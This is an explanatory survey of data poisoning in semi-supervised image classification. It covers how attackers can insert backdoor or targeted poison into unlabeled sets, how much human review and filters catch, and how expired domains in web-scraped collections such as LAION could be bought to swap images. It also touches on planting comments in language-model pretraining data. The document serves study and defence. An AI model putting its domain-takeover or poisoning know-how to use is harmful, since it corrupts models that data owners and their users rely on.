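# Poisoning the unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning

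## How a model learns from unlabeled data, and what poisoning it means

Semi-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on a small labeled set, in which every example comes with its correct answer, and a much larger unlabeled set, which holds examples without answers. In image classification, the focus of most of the research discussed here, an example is a picture and its label is the name of a class, such as "cat" or "truck". Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the trained model makes errors that benefit the attacker. Semi-supervised learning is vulnerable to a distinctive form of poisoning, in which an attacker who can only add images to the unlabeled set may still determine how the model classifies a particular input.

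Unlabeled data is useful because labels are expensive. A hospital may own thousands of scans, but each label takes a doctor's time. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with only 250 labels, 25 for each class. Their method, also called FixMatch, used the rest of the 50,000 training images without labels and reached 94.93% accuracy on new images. A model trained on only the 250 labeled images reached about 61%. In *MixMatch*, Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measured about 96% for a network of the same design trained with all 50,000 labels, so the unlabeled images made up for nearly all of the missing labels.

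### One training step of FixMatch

FixMatch trains for about a million steps. Each step takes 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the answers it should give. The step then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. For a labeled image, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

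An unlabeled image has no correct class on record, so the program has to produce a substitute:

1. It makes a lightly changed copy of the image (weak augmentation), mirrored half of the time and shifted by up to 12.5% in each direction.
2. The model assigns a probability to every class for this copy. The most probable class becomes the image's pseudo-label.
3. The program compares that probability with the confidence threshold, 0.95. If it is lower, the image adds nothing to the loss in this step.
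4. It makes another copy of the original image and distorts it heavily (strong augmentation), with random changes of colour, contrast or angle and a blanked-out patch.
5. It computes the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the model's prediction for the distorted copy.

As a formula, the loss on the unlabeled images is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p_m(y\mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

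Here μB is the number of unlabeled images in the batch, and u_b is one of them. q_b is the model's probabilities for the weakly augmented copy, q̂_b is the pseudo-label, and τ is the threshold. 𝒜 is strong augmentation, p_m is the model's prediction, and H is cross-entropy. The 1 followed by a condition equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise.

Suppose a batch contains two images, A and B. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for the weakly augmented copy of image A. This is above the 0.95 threshold, so "cat" becomes the label. If the model gives "cat" only 0.60 for the heavily distorted copy, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The top class for the weakly augmented copy of image B is "dog" at 0.80. This is below the threshold, so image B contributes zero, whatever the model predicts for its distorted copy. Image B still counts in the divisor, so the loss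 is (0.51 + 0) / 2, or about 0.26. The program adds this to the loss on the labeled images, and the next weight update makes "cat" more probable for the distorted copy of image A.

This calculation doesn't use the true class of image A, so if the image shows a dog, the loss is still 0.26 and the weights shift just as far toward "cat".

The divisor is a minor detail, but it has some bearing on poisoning. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) instead divide the FixMatch loss by the number of images that passed the threshold, which would make the example's result 0.51. Early in training, when few images pass, a single confident image could make up the whole unlabeled loss. Their version would count its full cross-entropy, while the original would count only 1/448 of it.

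Sohn and colleagues measured how often pseudo-labels are wrong in normal training. At the end of a run with 250 labels, 98% of the unlabeled images cleared the threshold, and 3.5% of those had a wrong pseudo-label. On 50,000 images, that is roughly 1,700 wrong pseudo-labels without any attacker. When they lowered the threshold to 0.25, every image cleared it, 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, and the error on test images rose from 4.8% to 6.4%. A high threshold keeps out many errors, but it filters by confidence rather than correctness, so it can fail on images chosen to get past it.

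The contrast between the two copies matters as much as the threshold, because the model has to derive the label from a weakly augmented copy and then learn to recover it from a strongly augmented one. This relies on an assumption that researchers call consistency, which is that a distorted image still shows the same thing, so the model's answer should stay the same. With weak augmentation on both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, little better than random guessing among ten classes. With strong augmentation on both, training broke down early.

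Two other methods, MixMatch and UDA, recur in the research on poisoning. MixMatch, by Berthelot and colleagues, averages the predictions for two weakly augmented copies of an image, sharpens the average, and trains on blends of labeled and unlabeled images with no confidence threshold. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between probabilities, so at MixMatch's setting, 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced UDA, short for Unsupervised Data Augmentation, which resembles FixMatch but trains toward all the sharpened probabilities instead of a single class. Its threshold on CIFAR-10 is 0.8, so it trains on an image whose highest class probability is 0.85, which FixMatch would exclude. Sohn and colleagues ran all three methods in the same code with 250 CIFAR-10 labels and found an error of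 11% for MixMatch, 9% for UDA and 5% for FixMatch.

Later methods vary the same scheme. FlexMatch (2021) adjusts the threshold for each class during training (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022, *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*). FreeMatch (2023) uses a threshold that adapts itself, and some work from 2024 starts from large pretrained models. *UniMatch V2* (2024), which applies semi-supervised learning to labeling image regions, cites both.

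### Today's predictions, tomorrow's labels

These methods all train in a loop. The model's current predictions serve as the labels used to update its weights, and the updated weights produce the next predictions. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, treats this loop as the underlying principle of the whole family of methods, and Shejwalkar and colleagues call it a "self-feedback mechanism".

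At the start of a FixMatch run, the model has low confidence in nearly all its predictions, so few unlabeled images pass the 0.95 confidence threshold. It first learns the labeled examples. Unlabeled images that closely resemble them then pass the threshold and are used in training as if they had labels. This makes the model more confident about images resembling those, and the process repeats, so a few labels can spread to many images. With one labeled image per class, ten in all, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 64% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy depended heavily on which ten images were labeled. The most typical images of each class gave a median of 78%, while ten outliers left the model at 10%, which is chance.

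Xie and colleagues give a mathematical picture of the process. Treat every image as a point and draw a line between two points whenever augmentation can turn one image into the other. If augmentation never changes what an image shows, no line runs from a cat to a truck, and the points form separate islands, each belonging to a single class. One labeled example then suffices for a whole island, because its label can spread along the lines. Let P_i be the probability that a labeled example falls on island i. With m labeled examples, the chance that a new image lies on an island without any label is

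$$\sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m$$

With ten islands of equal size this is 0.9 to the power m: about 35% for ten labels and 1.5% for forty.

The method depends on near neighbours belonging to the same class. Designers choose augmentations that meet this condition on ordinary photographs. But anyone can make a series of images that gradually fades from a cat into a truck. Such a series breaks the condition because each image is a near neighbour of the next, even where the class changes. Carlini's attack on single inputs grew out of this idea.

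Whoever chooses the unlabeled images has some influence over the labels the model gives them. Connor and Emanuele tested this by blending images of one class with images of other classes and giving the blends to a network already trained on CIFAR-10. As the share of the other image grew, the network gave fewer blends the label of the original class, and its answers spread more evenly over the other classes. An attacker can therefore steer pseudo-labels by choosing the mixture, but only loosely. Pseudo-labels change as the model changes, and if the model stays unsure about a poisoned image, that image has no effect on a method with a confidence threshold. An attacker who can write labels in ordinary supervised learning has neither problem.

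### Poisoning and its aims

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. Evasion attacks instead alter the input to a trained model.

An attacker can poison training data to reduce a model's overall accuracy, which NIST calls an availability attack because the model becomes useless to its owner. Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter using training messages that were labeled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to reject legitimate mail. According to Carlini, modifying just 1% of the training data was enough to reduce the filter's accuracy to chance.

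A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input, such as a particular photograph, without affecting other inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model assign any input that carries a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has picked, the target class. In BadNets, the first attack of this sort, Gu and colleagues in 2017 put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to the target class. The trained model then assigned other images with the patch to that class too.

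A model's owner will notice an availability attack through ordinary testing. Targeted and backdoor attacks are harder to catch because they aim to preserve clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. Carlini studied targeted attacks on the unlabeled set, while Shejwalkar and colleagues and Connor and Emanuele studied backdoors.

Writers on poisoning also distinguish clean-label from dirty-label poison. If the target class is "dog", a photograph of a cat with a trigger on it and the label "dog" is dirty-label poison, and a human checker could spot the mismatch. A photograph of a real dog with the same trigger and label is clean-label poison. When the data has no labels, the distinction depends on the definition used. NIST calls poisoning clean-label whenever the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, so every attack on unlabeled images is clean-label.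 Shejwalkar and colleagues classify poison by the image's content, which keeps the distinction useful. In their usage, an unlabeled dog with a trigger is clean-label poison for the target class "dog", since its natural label is the one the attacker wants. An unlabeled cat that the attacker hopes will be pseudo-labeled "dog" is dirty-label poison.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know. In unlabeled-only poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the unlabeled set or alters existing ones. Researchers usually assume that the victim gathers images from the public internet, where the attacker can upload them. Carlini limits the poison to less than 1% of the unlabeled set, a common limit in this research. On CIFAR-10, that means fewer than 500 images.

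The attacker has no access to the labeled examples, their labels, the training code or the model's weights. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that tampering with code or weights requires privileged access to the victim's systems, whereas contributing data does not. They also consider access to the labeled set unrealistic, because the set is small and its owner inspects it closely. The attacker also cannot control the random augmentations applied to the poison.

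The studies differ in how much the attacker knows, and a success rate means little without that information. Carlini's basic attacker knows the training method, the type of network and at least one image from the labeled set, which might have leaked. Carlini also tested an attacker who has no labeled image. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who knows the training method and the names of the classes but not the type of network or any of the victim's data. Their attack does start from images of the target class, though these are easy to find for a class like "dog". Connor and Emanuele also assume that the attacker doesn't know the network design.

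A backdoor attack also requires someone to add the trigger, after training, to the input that the model is meant to misclassify. A targeted attack does not require access to the input at that stage, because the chosen input can reach the model unchanged.

### Measures and test sets

The poison rate is the share of the data that the attacker supplied, but authors calculate it from different totals. Carlini divides by the size of the unlabeled set, while Connor and Emanuele divide by the size of the whole training set. When 250 of 50,000 images are labeled, the two rates are almost the same, and 0.1% is about 50 images either way. If the victim had as many labeled as unlabeled examples, the rates would differ by a factor of two.

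The attack success rate also has two meanings. For a targeted attack, it is the share of attempts that succeed, and each attempt requires training a model from scratch. One FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took Carlini 20 hours on a graphics processor, so most of his results are based on eight attempts, and a single attempt changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. For a backdoor attack, the rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 such images, so the rate is precise for one trained model but a poor guide to how the next training run would turn out. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore report the median of five runs on CIFAR-10, but only a single run on CIFAR-100, which takes more computation.

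Four collections of images serve as test sets in most of this work:

- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, as described by Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images for each.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers; the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 extra ones.
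- STL-10, from Stanford University, has larger images of 96 by 96 pixels in ten classes, 5,000 of them labeled for training and 100,000 unlabeled.

Poison rates on SVHN are not comparable across studies because they use datasets of different sizes. Carlini includes the extra digits, for a total of 604,388 images, while Shejwalkar and colleagues use only the 73,257 training images. A 0.2% poison rate is therefore about 1,200 images for Carlini and fewer than 150 for Shejwalkar and colleagues.

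The unlabeled data in experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN is also artificial. Every image in these datasets has a label, and researchers create the unlabeled set by discarding most of the labels. Apart from the poison, every image in that set belongs to one of the classes, which can't be expected of images scraped from the internet. STL-10 is more realistic, because its unlabeled images come from a similar but different source and some belong to none of the ten classes. But it is slow to work with, and a single FixMatch run took Carlini more than five days.

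## The argument from cost: why unlabeled data gets less review

Unlabeled-only poisoning fails if someone inspects every image before training and throws out the bad ones. The worry about it therefore starts from a claim about human effort, that people look at labeled data and mostly don't look at unlabeled data. Carlini derives this claim from what the two kinds of data cost:

1. Unlabeled data is worth having because it is cheap, and it is cheap because nobody spends time on each item.
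2. Reviewing every item takes about as much human work as labeling every item.
3. An owner who reviewed the whole unlabeled set would lose the saving that made it attractive, and might as well label it.
4. Owners therefore leave most of their unlabeled data unreviewed, and an attacker can add to it with little risk of discovery.

The claim that unlabeled data gets less review is an inference from incentives. Carlini writes that unlabeled datasets get "strictly less review than labeled datasets", Shejwalkar and colleagues call labeled data "well-inspected" and unlabeled data "non-inspected", and Connor and Emanuele write that semi-supervised methods do not typically involve close review of the unlabeled samples. None of them gives figures for how much review any real dataset gets. All three papers make the same inference, so their agreement doesn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.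 Only audits of real collections can show how much their owners review them.

The conclusion is hard to doubt at the largest scale. Carlini mentions an image classifier whose makers gathered a billion photographs from Instagram. At five seconds each, viewing them all would take 1.39 million hours, or about 700 people working full time for a year. Most unlabeled datasets are far smaller, and for those the argument depends on actual prices.

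### A worked review budget

The figures in this example are assumptions. A company has a million unlabeled images from the internet and another 5,000 that it plans to label. A person needs 5 seconds to check that an image is plausible, meaning it shows roughly the right sort of thing, and 20 seconds to label it.

| What people do | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| Label the 5,000 and look at nothing else | 28 |
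| Label the 5,000 and check the million for plausibility | 1,417 |
| Label everything | 5,583 |

The plausibility check would take about 1,390 hours, and labeling the million images would take about 5,560. On these numbers, review takes a quarter of the time that labeling does, so Carlini's second step is too strong. The company could check every image and still keep three quarters of the time saved. But a company that has chosen semi-supervised learning has budgeted 28 hours, and the check would multiply that by fifty, so it is still reasonable to conclude that most owners will skip it.

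A spot check is cheaper still. Suppose the attacker has supplied 0.1% of the unlabeled set, which is 1,000 images. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 images at random spends about an hour and a half. The chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

Inspecting 3,000 images, which takes about four hours, raises the chance of finding at least one poisoned image to 95%. A company can therefore find out quickly that someone has tampered with its data. Removing the poison takes much longer, because finding one poisoned image leaves the other 999 in place. Random inspection removes poison only in proportion to the share of images inspected, so getting rid of 90% of it would take about 1,250 hours. One discovery can still be very useful if the poison came from a single website or account, since the company can then drop everything from that source.

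The calculation also assumes a reviewer who recognises poison on sight.

### The label as a cross-check

A second reason to expect less protection for unlabeled data is that reviewers have no labels to check. In labeled data, a reviewer can compare each label with the content and catch dirty-label poison, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". In an unlabeled set of animal pictures, the same photograph would not look out of place.

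Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that wrong labels make poisoned images easier to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to compute the loss on the given label for each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which carried a trigger and, in most cases, a wrong label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, roughly thirty times the 0.6 expected in a random 300. About 80 poisoned images remained undiscovered.

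The same shortcut also works for accidental labeling errors. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) re-examined the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It used several models to propose labels and kept the original label wherever every model agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to review.

Several standard filters rely on labels too. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that Deep k-NN flags an example when its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Other filters sort the examples by class and search each class for a subgroup that differs from the rest. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), many dirty-label attacks produce this pattern.

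Running these filters on pseudo-labels instead would miss successful poisoning. The poison is meant to influence the pseudo-labels, and once it has, the pseudo-label of a poisoned image matches the model's own prediction. A separate classifier trained only on the labeled set would be more independent, but with 40 or 250 labels it would also be weak. It would have no given label to check, so it could provide only the confidence of its own prediction, and methods like FixMatch already filter by confidence.

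### How much cheaper a look is than a label

Carlini acknowledges that quickly checking an image can cost much less than labeling it. It may take a doctor to say whether a scan shows a disease, but anyone can throw out a picture that isn't a scan. Similarly, he contrasts asking whether an image resembles "anything like a dog" with asking which of more than 100 breeds it shows.

Timings of human workers support him. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) found that people working at their own pace took 1.7 seconds per image to answer a yes-or-no question about a dog. Choosing among many classes takes far longer. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) estimates that sorting 20,000 images into 200 classes takes 1.13 million seconds, or 57 seconds per image, even with a method that saves questions by grouping related classes. At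 these speeds, a million images would take about 470 hours to check and 15,700 hours to label. That is a ratio of 33, compared with the ratio of 4 assumed in the example above.

Krishna and colleagues then made the yes-or-no question faster. They showed each image to five workers for a tenth of a second apiece and used a statistical model to match each delayed key press to its image. This took half a second of work per image and matched the 97% precision of a majority vote among three unhurried workers. A million images would take only 140 hours. But 97% precision means that three in a hundred accepted images do not show what they should. That may be good enough for assembling a dataset, but it is a weak check against poisoning, since the attacker in the example needs only one image in a thousand.

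For other tasks, checking an example takes nearly as much work as labeling it. ImageNet's original labelers saw an image with one proposed label and confirmed or rejected it. They did not have to choose among 1,000 classes, which *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls infeasible for untrained people. A reviewer who asks "is this a pug?" of each image does the same work as those labelers did. Simple rating tasks can also be so quick that a plausibility check could hardly be faster. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) timed volunteers, most of them high-school students, who rated storm and fire damage to buildings in aerial pictures. The median time was between 1.3 and 2 seconds per building outline, depending on whether the picture came from a drone, an aircraft or a satellite.

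The premise that review costs as much as labeling therefore becomes less accurate as labeling gets harder, such as when it requires an expert or a choice among many similar classes. This weakens the argument, because difficult labeling is the main reason to use semi-supervised learning. A hospital that can't afford to have a doctor label each scan could probably afford to have a clerk review it.

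All of these timings are for people doing the work. A good image model can now check or label images without a person, which makes both jobs cheaper. An owner with access to such a model might label everything, leaving no unlabeled set to poison. Otherwise the owner could use the model to screen the unlabeled images, and the attacker would have to get images past it instead of a tired reviewer.

### What a reviewer can recognise

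A low-cost check helps only against poison that looks wrong. It would catch pictures of the wrong subject and probably images that visibly blend a cat with a truck. A real photograph of a dog with a faint pattern over it would get through. A labeler would also accept that photograph and label it "dog".

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested human review for *META-SIFT*. They made 16 poisoned datasets from CIFAR-10, each using a different attack. Each dataset had 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. They hired 48 professional annotators from three data-labeling companies and gave each dataset to three of them. The annotators saw every image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and fitted the label.

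The annotators caught about 92% of the poison when only the label was wrong, and about 89% when the attacker had changed both image and label. When the attacker had altered the image but left the label correct, they missed more than 86%. Marking a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90%. The annotators also flagged 9% of the clean images as poisoned.

If those rates held in the example of a million images, a reviewer would recognise only 14% of the poisoned images and so have a 13% chance of noticing any in a sample of 1,000, down from 63%. A reviewer who went through the whole set would flag about 91,000 clean images along with 140 poisoned ones. The rates may well not hold, since Zeng and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny. An odd texture might be easier to see in a large photograph.

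Han and colleagues conclude that verifying clean-label poison takes deliberate scrutiny of each example, and that rapid visual screening isn't enough. Such scrutiny takes much more effort than labeling and isn't part of it. The extra attention a labeled set receives therefore protects it well against wrong labels but barely against doctored images with correct labels. Human review of either the labeled or the unlabeled set is a weak obstacle to an attacker whose poison looks natural and belongs to the class it appears to show.

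Labeled data is also less thoroughly inspected than the phrase "well-inspected" suggests. According to Manzini and colleagues, all the labels in xBD, a dataset of building damage, were checked for obvious errors, but experts reviewed only a random 4%. In the project that Manzini and colleagues studied, a committee changed 7% of the labels on drone images and 21% of those on satellite images after a reviewer had approved every image. These changes reflected disagreements about damage, not attacks. Still, most of the committee's changes to aircraft and satellite labels concerned buildings that the reviewer had left alone, which suggests that when a single pass of review fails, it is mostly by missing bad labels.

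The first step of Carlini's argument, that nobody spends effort on individual unlabeled items, also isn't true of every owner. Some have reasons other than security to be selective. *Not All Unlabeled Data Are Equal* (2026) studies models that predict the properties of molecules, using a pool of more than 400,000 unlabeled molecules. Its results suggest that the composition of the unlabeled set may matter more than its size. An owner who takes this seriously will select data instead of using everything. But selecting data for usefulness is not a security check, and poison that closely resembles a wanted class might be selected first.

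### Reviewing only the suspicious few

Careful human review of every example is too expensive, but software could pick out a small number of suspicious examples for people to examine, as Carlini proposes. If a filter flags 1% of the million images, checking those 10,000 for plausibility takes 14 hours, and examining each for a full minute takes 167. A company could afford either, even if it would never pay for the 1,390 hours needed to check all the images for plausibility.

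The low cost of unlabeled data discourages review, but it may also make review unnecessary, because the owner can discard examples on weak evidence. Deleting a labeled example wastes the work that went into the label, while an unlabeled image costs almost nothing and is easy to replace. Carlini advises collecting a few percent more unlabeled data than necessary, so that the owner can delete whatever looks suspicious.

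All of this depends on whether the filter ranks the poison among the suspicious 1%. An attacker who knows the filter can try to design poison that it misses, so we have to test actual filters to find out and can't infer the answer from the cost of human review.

### Three senses of "easier to corrupt"

In Carlini's conference talk, "Unlabeled data can be poisoned" and "Our attack works" are separate claims. The common claim that unlabeled data is easier to corrupt than labeled data can mean at least three things, namely that poison gets in more easily, that people are less likely to notice it, or that it does more damage once it is there.

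There is a good case that attackers can get into unlabeled data more easily, though part of the reason is that there is more of it. Suppose the company in the example draws its 5,000 images for labeling at random from the same internet pool as the rest, and the attacker has supplied 0.1% of the pool. About five poisoned images then land in the labeled set and about a thousand in the unlabeled set. The poison rate is the same in both, but a person looks at each of the five and gives it a label that the attacker doesn't control. If the labeled images come from a closed source, such as a hospital's own archive, the attacker can poison only the unlabeled set. Shejwalkar and colleagues put most weight on ease of entry, arguing that attackers can poison unlabeled data while knowing almost nothing about the victim's system.

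Whether poison is harder to notice in unlabeled data than in labeled data depends on the kind of poison. If an attacker wants the model to call a cat a dog, an unlabeled cat image has no wrong label to give it away. Crudely blended images are easy to spot, but only if someone looks at them. Labelers are already bad at spotting natural-looking poison images whose content fits the target class, so leaving these images unlabeled makes them only slightly harder to catch.

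The argument from cost doesn't show whether poison does more damage in labeled or unlabeled data. An attacker who can write labels doesn't depend on pseudo-labels, so there is some reason to expect poison in labeled data to do more harm. Carlini notes that a single mislabeled copy of the chosen input is enough to teach the wrong answer to a network large enough to memorise its training data. His attack on the unlabeled set of CIFAR-10 uses about 50 images, a poison rate of 0.1%. He prefers to compare that rate with the 1% of the training data that a leading clean-label attack needed, and by that standard the unlabeled attack looks ten times as efficient. Which attack ranks as stronger depends on whether the attacker poisoning labeled data can write the labels, so a fair comparison has to specify that first.

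## What is known of real data collections

Researchers have examined real collections to find out how much of the data an outsider could change and what had already got in unnoticed. Most of these collections pair images with captions, and developers use them mainly to train image generators and models that match images to text. But anyone can drop the captions and use the images as unlabeled data.

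### Lists of web addresses

LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION published in 2022, lists web addresses and captions for more than five billion images but does not include the images themselves. Users have to download them from the websites that host them. The files would fill several hundred terabytes, and sharing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes the same procedure for scraped image-text collections in general, and notes that whoever owns an address can replace the image behind it.

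Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such collections an outsider could have taken over. Website owners rent their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can rent the name and decide what its addresses show. The researchers counted the images whose domain had lapsed and was for sale. For $60 a year or less, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION collection (about 41,000 images), or of COYO-700M, a similar one (about 75,000 images). The last column of the table gives the minimum share that $1,000 would have bought.

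| Collection | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
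| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older collections are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

Carlini's attack on single inputs used poison equal to 0.1% of the unlabeled set. If an attacker needs the same share, $60 buys a tenth of it, and $1,000 buys enough for COYO-700M, Conceptual 12M and the three face collections at the bottom of the table, but not for LAION-400M.

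This comparison probably makes the attack look harder than it is, because few people would use all of LAION-400M as the unlabeled set for a classifier. Suppose an owner selects a million pictures whose captions mention cats or dogs. An attacker can use the same captions to find those pictures. A thousand of them would be 0.1% of the owner's unlabeled set but only 0.00025% of LAION-400M. If animal pictures are as likely as others to be on expired domains, about 7,100 of the million are on such domains. The price would depend on how many domains host them, but it need not be high. For a simulated attack on an image-text model, Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 images with suitable captions on domains that cost $1,000 in total.

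An attacker who takes over a domain can change the image but not the caption in the published list. This limits attacks on models that learn from captions, but not attacks on semi-supervised classifiers, whose owners use captions at most to choose the pictures.

Taking over a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues rented six expired domains from each collection, answered every request with "not found", and logged who made the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, with at least 29 a month for CC-3M alone. People still rebuild collections by downloading the images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports the state, in April 2026, of a download from the DataComp address lists, which were released three years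 earlier. These measurements show that an outsider could have inserted images, but not that a semi-supervised model trained on those images would have gone wrong.

### The same weakness in labeled collections

The most exposed collections in the table are labeled. VGG Face, FaceScrub and PubFig list the name of the person in each photograph alongside the photograph's web address, so someone who takes over an address can put a different face under the old name. Human reviewers are best at catching this kind of poison, called dirty-label poison, but here it arrives after the review, which protects an image only if the model trains on the same image the reviewer saw.

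Incidents1M, a labeled collection of disaster images, also provides labels and web addresses but not the image files. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that downloads images from this list until it has 100,000 intact ones. The program rejects partial downloads and error pages that appear to be image files, but those checks would not stop an intact photograph of something other than what the label describes.

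Labeled data is usually assumed to be inspected, unlike unlabeled data. This assumption therefore holds best when owners store the labeled set themselves. If both sets are lists of web addresses, an attacker can change the images in either one, and changing those in the labeled set gives the attacker control over image-label pairs.

### Checking that an image is still the same

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. Carlini and colleagues asked the makers of each collection to publish a hash for every image, so that downloading programs could discard files that no longer match. Six collections did so, including LAION-400M and CC-3M. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

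Hashes help only if someone checks the downloaded files against them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them. Three more collections appeared after the researchers first published their warning, and none included hashes.

The check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were still exactly the same file, so an owner who enforced the check would keep a third of the collection. Most of the other 1.8 million changes were presumably harmless, since websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Documents change too. *RefinedGAW* (2026), an index of German academic web pages, includes a test from August 2026 in which 40% of the listed PDF files were still available and 23% were still identical to the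 archived copy.

A fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores the images themselves, so users don't have to download them again from websites that may have changed hands.

Strict hash checking is easier to afford for unlabeled data than for labeled data, for the same reason that deleting suspicious examples is.

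A matching hash guarantees only that the user receives the same file the collection's maker received. If an attacker uploads a poisoned picture before the crawler arrives, the maker will publish a valid hash for it. Unlabeled-only poisoning usually assumes that the attacker uploads data before it is collected.

### Contributing to other people's websites

An attacker can also post material on someone else's website. The available measurements show how likely such material is to reach a finished collection, but they are for text, which goes through different filters than images.

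Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its articles on a regular schedule. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before then still contains it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that well-timed changes could have reached the published copy of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on accounts would keep a real attacker well below these rates. They recommended that Wikipedia copy articles in a random order, or hold each copy back until trusted editors have had time to correct it.

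Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed reader comments through the steps that turn web pages into training text. They started from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages. The planted text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters of an open language-model project. The chance that a page takes a planted comment all the way into the training data is the product of the three rates:

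$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Out of 100,000 pages, about 3,400 had comments, 2,440 of those yielded the planted text, and 134 ended up in the training data. The poison itself had little effect on the filtering, since only 7.2% of pages passed with their original comments. The filters mostly removed poison by rejecting the whole page as low quality.

The result depends on one set of filters, and it may be too high because the researchers did not test whether live websites would block automated comments. They also found that text planted in online advertisements had no realistic chance of getting into a dataset, because it does not appear in the plain text that these crawlers extract.

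The recent DataComp download kept only images whose shorter side was at least 256 pixels, and this rule removed more downloaded files than any other. It would have removed a poisoned image the size of those in CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels on each side. An attacker can easily meet such a requirement, but experiments on ready-made test sets do not include this filtering step.

### What audits found after release

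LAION-5B shows how long unwanted material can remain in a public collection. LAION called it "uncurated" and warned users about disturbing content. LAION later said it had also run automatic filters for illegal material before release. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the collection included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew its datasets (Fortune, 2023) and released a cleaned version the following August (LAION, 2024). It had removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*.

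That is about one entry in 2.6 million. The four-hour spot check of 3,000 random pictures described earlier would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of including one. Thiel relied largely on matching the collection against fingerprints of known abuse images, which child-protection organisations keep. Nobody has a comparable list of poisoned images, so an audit of this kind can show that the original filters failed but not that a collection is free of poison.

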